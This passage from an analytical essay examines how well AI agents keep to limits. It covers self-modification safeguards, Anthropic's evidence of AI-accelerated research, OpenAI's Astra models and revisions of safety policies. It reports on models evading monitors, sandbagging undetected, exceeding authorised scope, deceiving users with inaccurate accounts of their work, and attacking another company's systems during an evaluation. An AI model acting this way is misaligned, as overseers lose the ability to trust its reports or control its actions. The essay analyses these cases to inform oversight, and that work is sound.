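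Outside checks that have to judge quality can also block improvements. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), safeguards on an agent's changes to itself cut the share of harmful changes (apparently those that worsened performance) from 12.4% to 6.2%, but raised the share of missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. The validation results agreed with later results only about 56% of the time, so the safeguards mostly made the agent more cautious without making it better at telling good changes from bad. An exact rule, such as the ban on editing tests, avoids this problem because it doesn't require judging quality.

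Many limits have no exact rule. A token can stop an agent from sending an email, but it can't ensure that the email is honest, and an agent may write toxic or made-up text without taking any forbidden action. Those limits still depend on training or on a learned judge, the kinds of protection that the studies of reasoning models and self-evolving agents found least reliable. The evidence for outside enforcement is also limited. The attacks on Soni's runtime used injected text against an agent running on a 7-billion-parameter model, so they don't show whether the boundary would hold against a much more capable agent that was itself looking for a way around it.

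## Observations from frontier developers and their outside testers

Much of the evidence on limits comes from models with a few billion parameters. Anthropic and OpenAI release far more capable models several times a year and run some of the same tests on each, so their results show how capability and compliance change from one release to the next. But these comparisons have no control group. If a new model keeps to its limits better than the last one, developers would need to compare it with a copy trained without the new safety measures to know whether those measures caused the improvement.

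### Faster code under the same checks

With every model release, Anthropic gives its language model Claude some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, and the result has to pass the same correctness checks each time. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

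There was a very large gain over 11 months while the goal and the checks stayed the same. Anthropic warns against reading much into the number 52, because it depends on how inefficient the starting code was and doesn't predict the speed-up in real training. The comparison between models is more informative, since they all started from the same code. But Anthropic designed the test, ran it on its own models and reported the results. A company that uses one test for every release may also unintentionally train models to suit it. Although the series shows how much capability rose under a fixed criterion, it doesn't show how much of the rise Claude produced, because Claude was speeding up a small model's training code, not improving itself.

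In another experiment, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open research problem, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model only matched its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The agents' result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, so the score overstated how useful their solution was.

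Progress is harder to measure where no exact check exists. Anthropic took 129 moments at which one of its researchers had pursued an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged the suggestions. It preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Knowing the outcome gives the judge some outside evidence, but it may still miss the same problems as the models it judges.

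### From faster code to faster research

Even an enormous speed-up on one kind of task may do little for research as a whole. Amdahl's law describes why. If AI makes a share $p$ of the work $s$ times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole becomes

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

times as fast. With $p = 0.5$, raising $s$ from 3 to 50 raises the total only from 1.5 to 1.96, and no value of $s$ can take it above 2. Anthropic says it has already met this problem, because its staff can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

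In the system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic concluded that the model was not close to replacing its researchers and had not crossed the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes that threshold as AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic's estimate in the Opus 5.5 system card that month was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

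METR gave an outside estimate in November, after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, short of doubling. But METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 times includes values both below and above doubling, and Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

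The estimate could be too high because the index measures tasks that are easy to check and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 times acceleration reported in an earlier Anthropic system card because METR includes models that Anthropic has not released. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but METR considers these polls very weak evidence.

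Outsiders can check little of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That may be a good reason to withhold them, but readers then have to rely on METR's judgement.

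METR's access changed the picture Anthropic had given in public. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the company's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

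On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for acceleration. According to Zinner, it based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed in current ones. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about the company's progress. A warning is of little use if it comes late, so it makes sense to base one on a forecast, but nobody outside the company can check a forecast the way they could rerun a test.

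### Staying within scope

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable broadly available model so far. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at respecting security boundaries and taking only the actions it was authorised to take. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to prompt injection, which covers attempts to redirect an agent through instructions hidden in a document or web page, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, reducing the failure rate from 3.77% to 0.21%.

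These results are a counterexample to the claim that greater capability always weakens limits. They don't show that greater capability strengthens limits, because OpenAI also changed the safety training, including the mix of data in pre-training and the grading in reinforcement learning.

Astra is also harder to monitor. It has more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers, and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. In adversarial tests it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. Evasion could distort the comparison of flags. If two models each misbehaved 100 times and monitors caught 80 cases from one and 40 from the other, the second would get half as many flags. Nothing shows that this happened with Astra, and most of the evidence on evasion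 comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. But OpenAI cautions in the system card that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, partly because models can sometimes tell that they are being tested.

The UK AI Security Institute found the opposite pattern in simulated cyberattacks, where Astra acted outside its authorised scope more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can therefore keep to its limits better than another in everyday coding but worse where attacking more widely is tempting, so an average over ordinary tasks is a poor guide to behaviour in such settings.

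Comparisons over a longer series of models are harder, because developers replace tests that have become too easy. OpenAI built one of its current sets of test conversations from cases that its existing models handled badly, and it advises against comparing the scores with those in earlier system cards. It also runs older models on the new tests, but this can favour the newer model. For one set of jailbreaks, OpenAI used attack programs to find prompts that worked on earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. It reduced another source of bias by taking half the prompts from an attack program that it had not used to generate training data.

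On September 28, OpenAI shelved Astra's immediate successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". It tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. It also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes gave users an inaccurate account of what it had done.

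NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the model had improved at persisting when a task became hard. This could be connected to its leaving its scope, because an agent that keeps trying will look for more ways around an obstacle, some of which may be unauthorised. But we can't establish from a single model that one change caused the other. We also can't tell from Jain's statement whether GPT-6.1 left its scope more often than GPT-6, or just as often but was judged by a stricter standard.

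OpenAI's release standard worked here like an acceptance test decided by people. It kept the model from the public, but it applied only after OpenAI had trained the model and run it internally. On November 17, the company released a new version, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had recently resumed training its most capable systems after a pause, this time without internet access. Like Soni's tokens, this limit is outside the model, and it works as long as the isolation holds. To know how much better GPT-6.2 keeps to its scope, outsiders would need both versions' results on the same tests.

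### Ratings of misalignment risk

Anthropic also publishes an overall judgement of the risk that a model will cause serious harm by acting against its developers' intentions. Its label for this risk has barely changed across three Claude models, though by its own account the risk has risen. It called the risk "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. *Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, quotes the rating for Opus 5 as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview".

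A risk rating can stay the same while the models' behaviour changes. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* combines the claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that their known misbehaviour should do little harm, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. If a new model broke rules more often, better monitoring could offset the added risk and leave the rating unchanged.

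Anthropic based its judgment of Opus 5 partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which it had already rated as very low risk. Opus 5 was no more capable overall, and tests found no new cause for concern. This reasoning is reasonable if the rating of Fable 5 was correct, but any error in that rating carries over to Opus 5. A series of such comparisons could also let risk build up, as small tolerated losses can under TRUST. Anthropic says its August assessment is limited partly because models may have stronger hidden abilities and recognise tests more often than it believes, and because their tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

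### Limits that their owners revise

The standards that models have to meet also changed during 2026. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage severe risks from its models, had included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a version without that pledge. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, includes a list of complaints from Nathan Calvin, who describes the change as abandoning unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about risk.

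In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argues that a pause by one company would mainly change who is in the lead, and that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. It expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Under its old pledge, whether Anthropic had to stop depended on its own models and safeguards. The new position may be better policy, but it is a different kind of limit because it also depends on what competitors do.

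By August, Anthropic had also updated its thresholds for automating AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. If a company reports in July that a model is below a threshold and in November that it has met one, we can't attribute the difference to progress without knowing whether the threshold's wording changed in between.

Some revisions tighten limits, and a policy that nobody could revise would prevent those too. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, isolated its training systems more strictly and raised its alignment thresholds. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

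Companies can also retire goals because they have met them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* is an archive of safety goals that the company has completed or significantly changed. One goal, set in February, was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. Anthropic reports that it achieved this in October, almost three months early. The archive keeps the original wording, so readers can at least compare the result with what the company promised.

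All these limits are external to the model. Claude can't rewrite Anthropic's policy, just as the coding agent can't edit tests in read-only storage. But a limit isn't fixed if its owner can revise it. A company has reasons to revise a limit just when it starts to constrain the company, because keeping it then does the most damage to sales or to a lead over competitors. The model and its owner may also become less separate as companies give their models more of the evaluation work. Anthropic's August report, for instance, includes Claude's review of the misalignment risk assessment, although people still make the decisions.

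A limit is harder to revise if someone other than the developer controls it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back" when something looks wrong. Anthropic's old pledge relied on the company's willingness, so the company could withdraw it by publishing a new policy. A legal requirement can change too, but a developer would have to persuade a legislature first.
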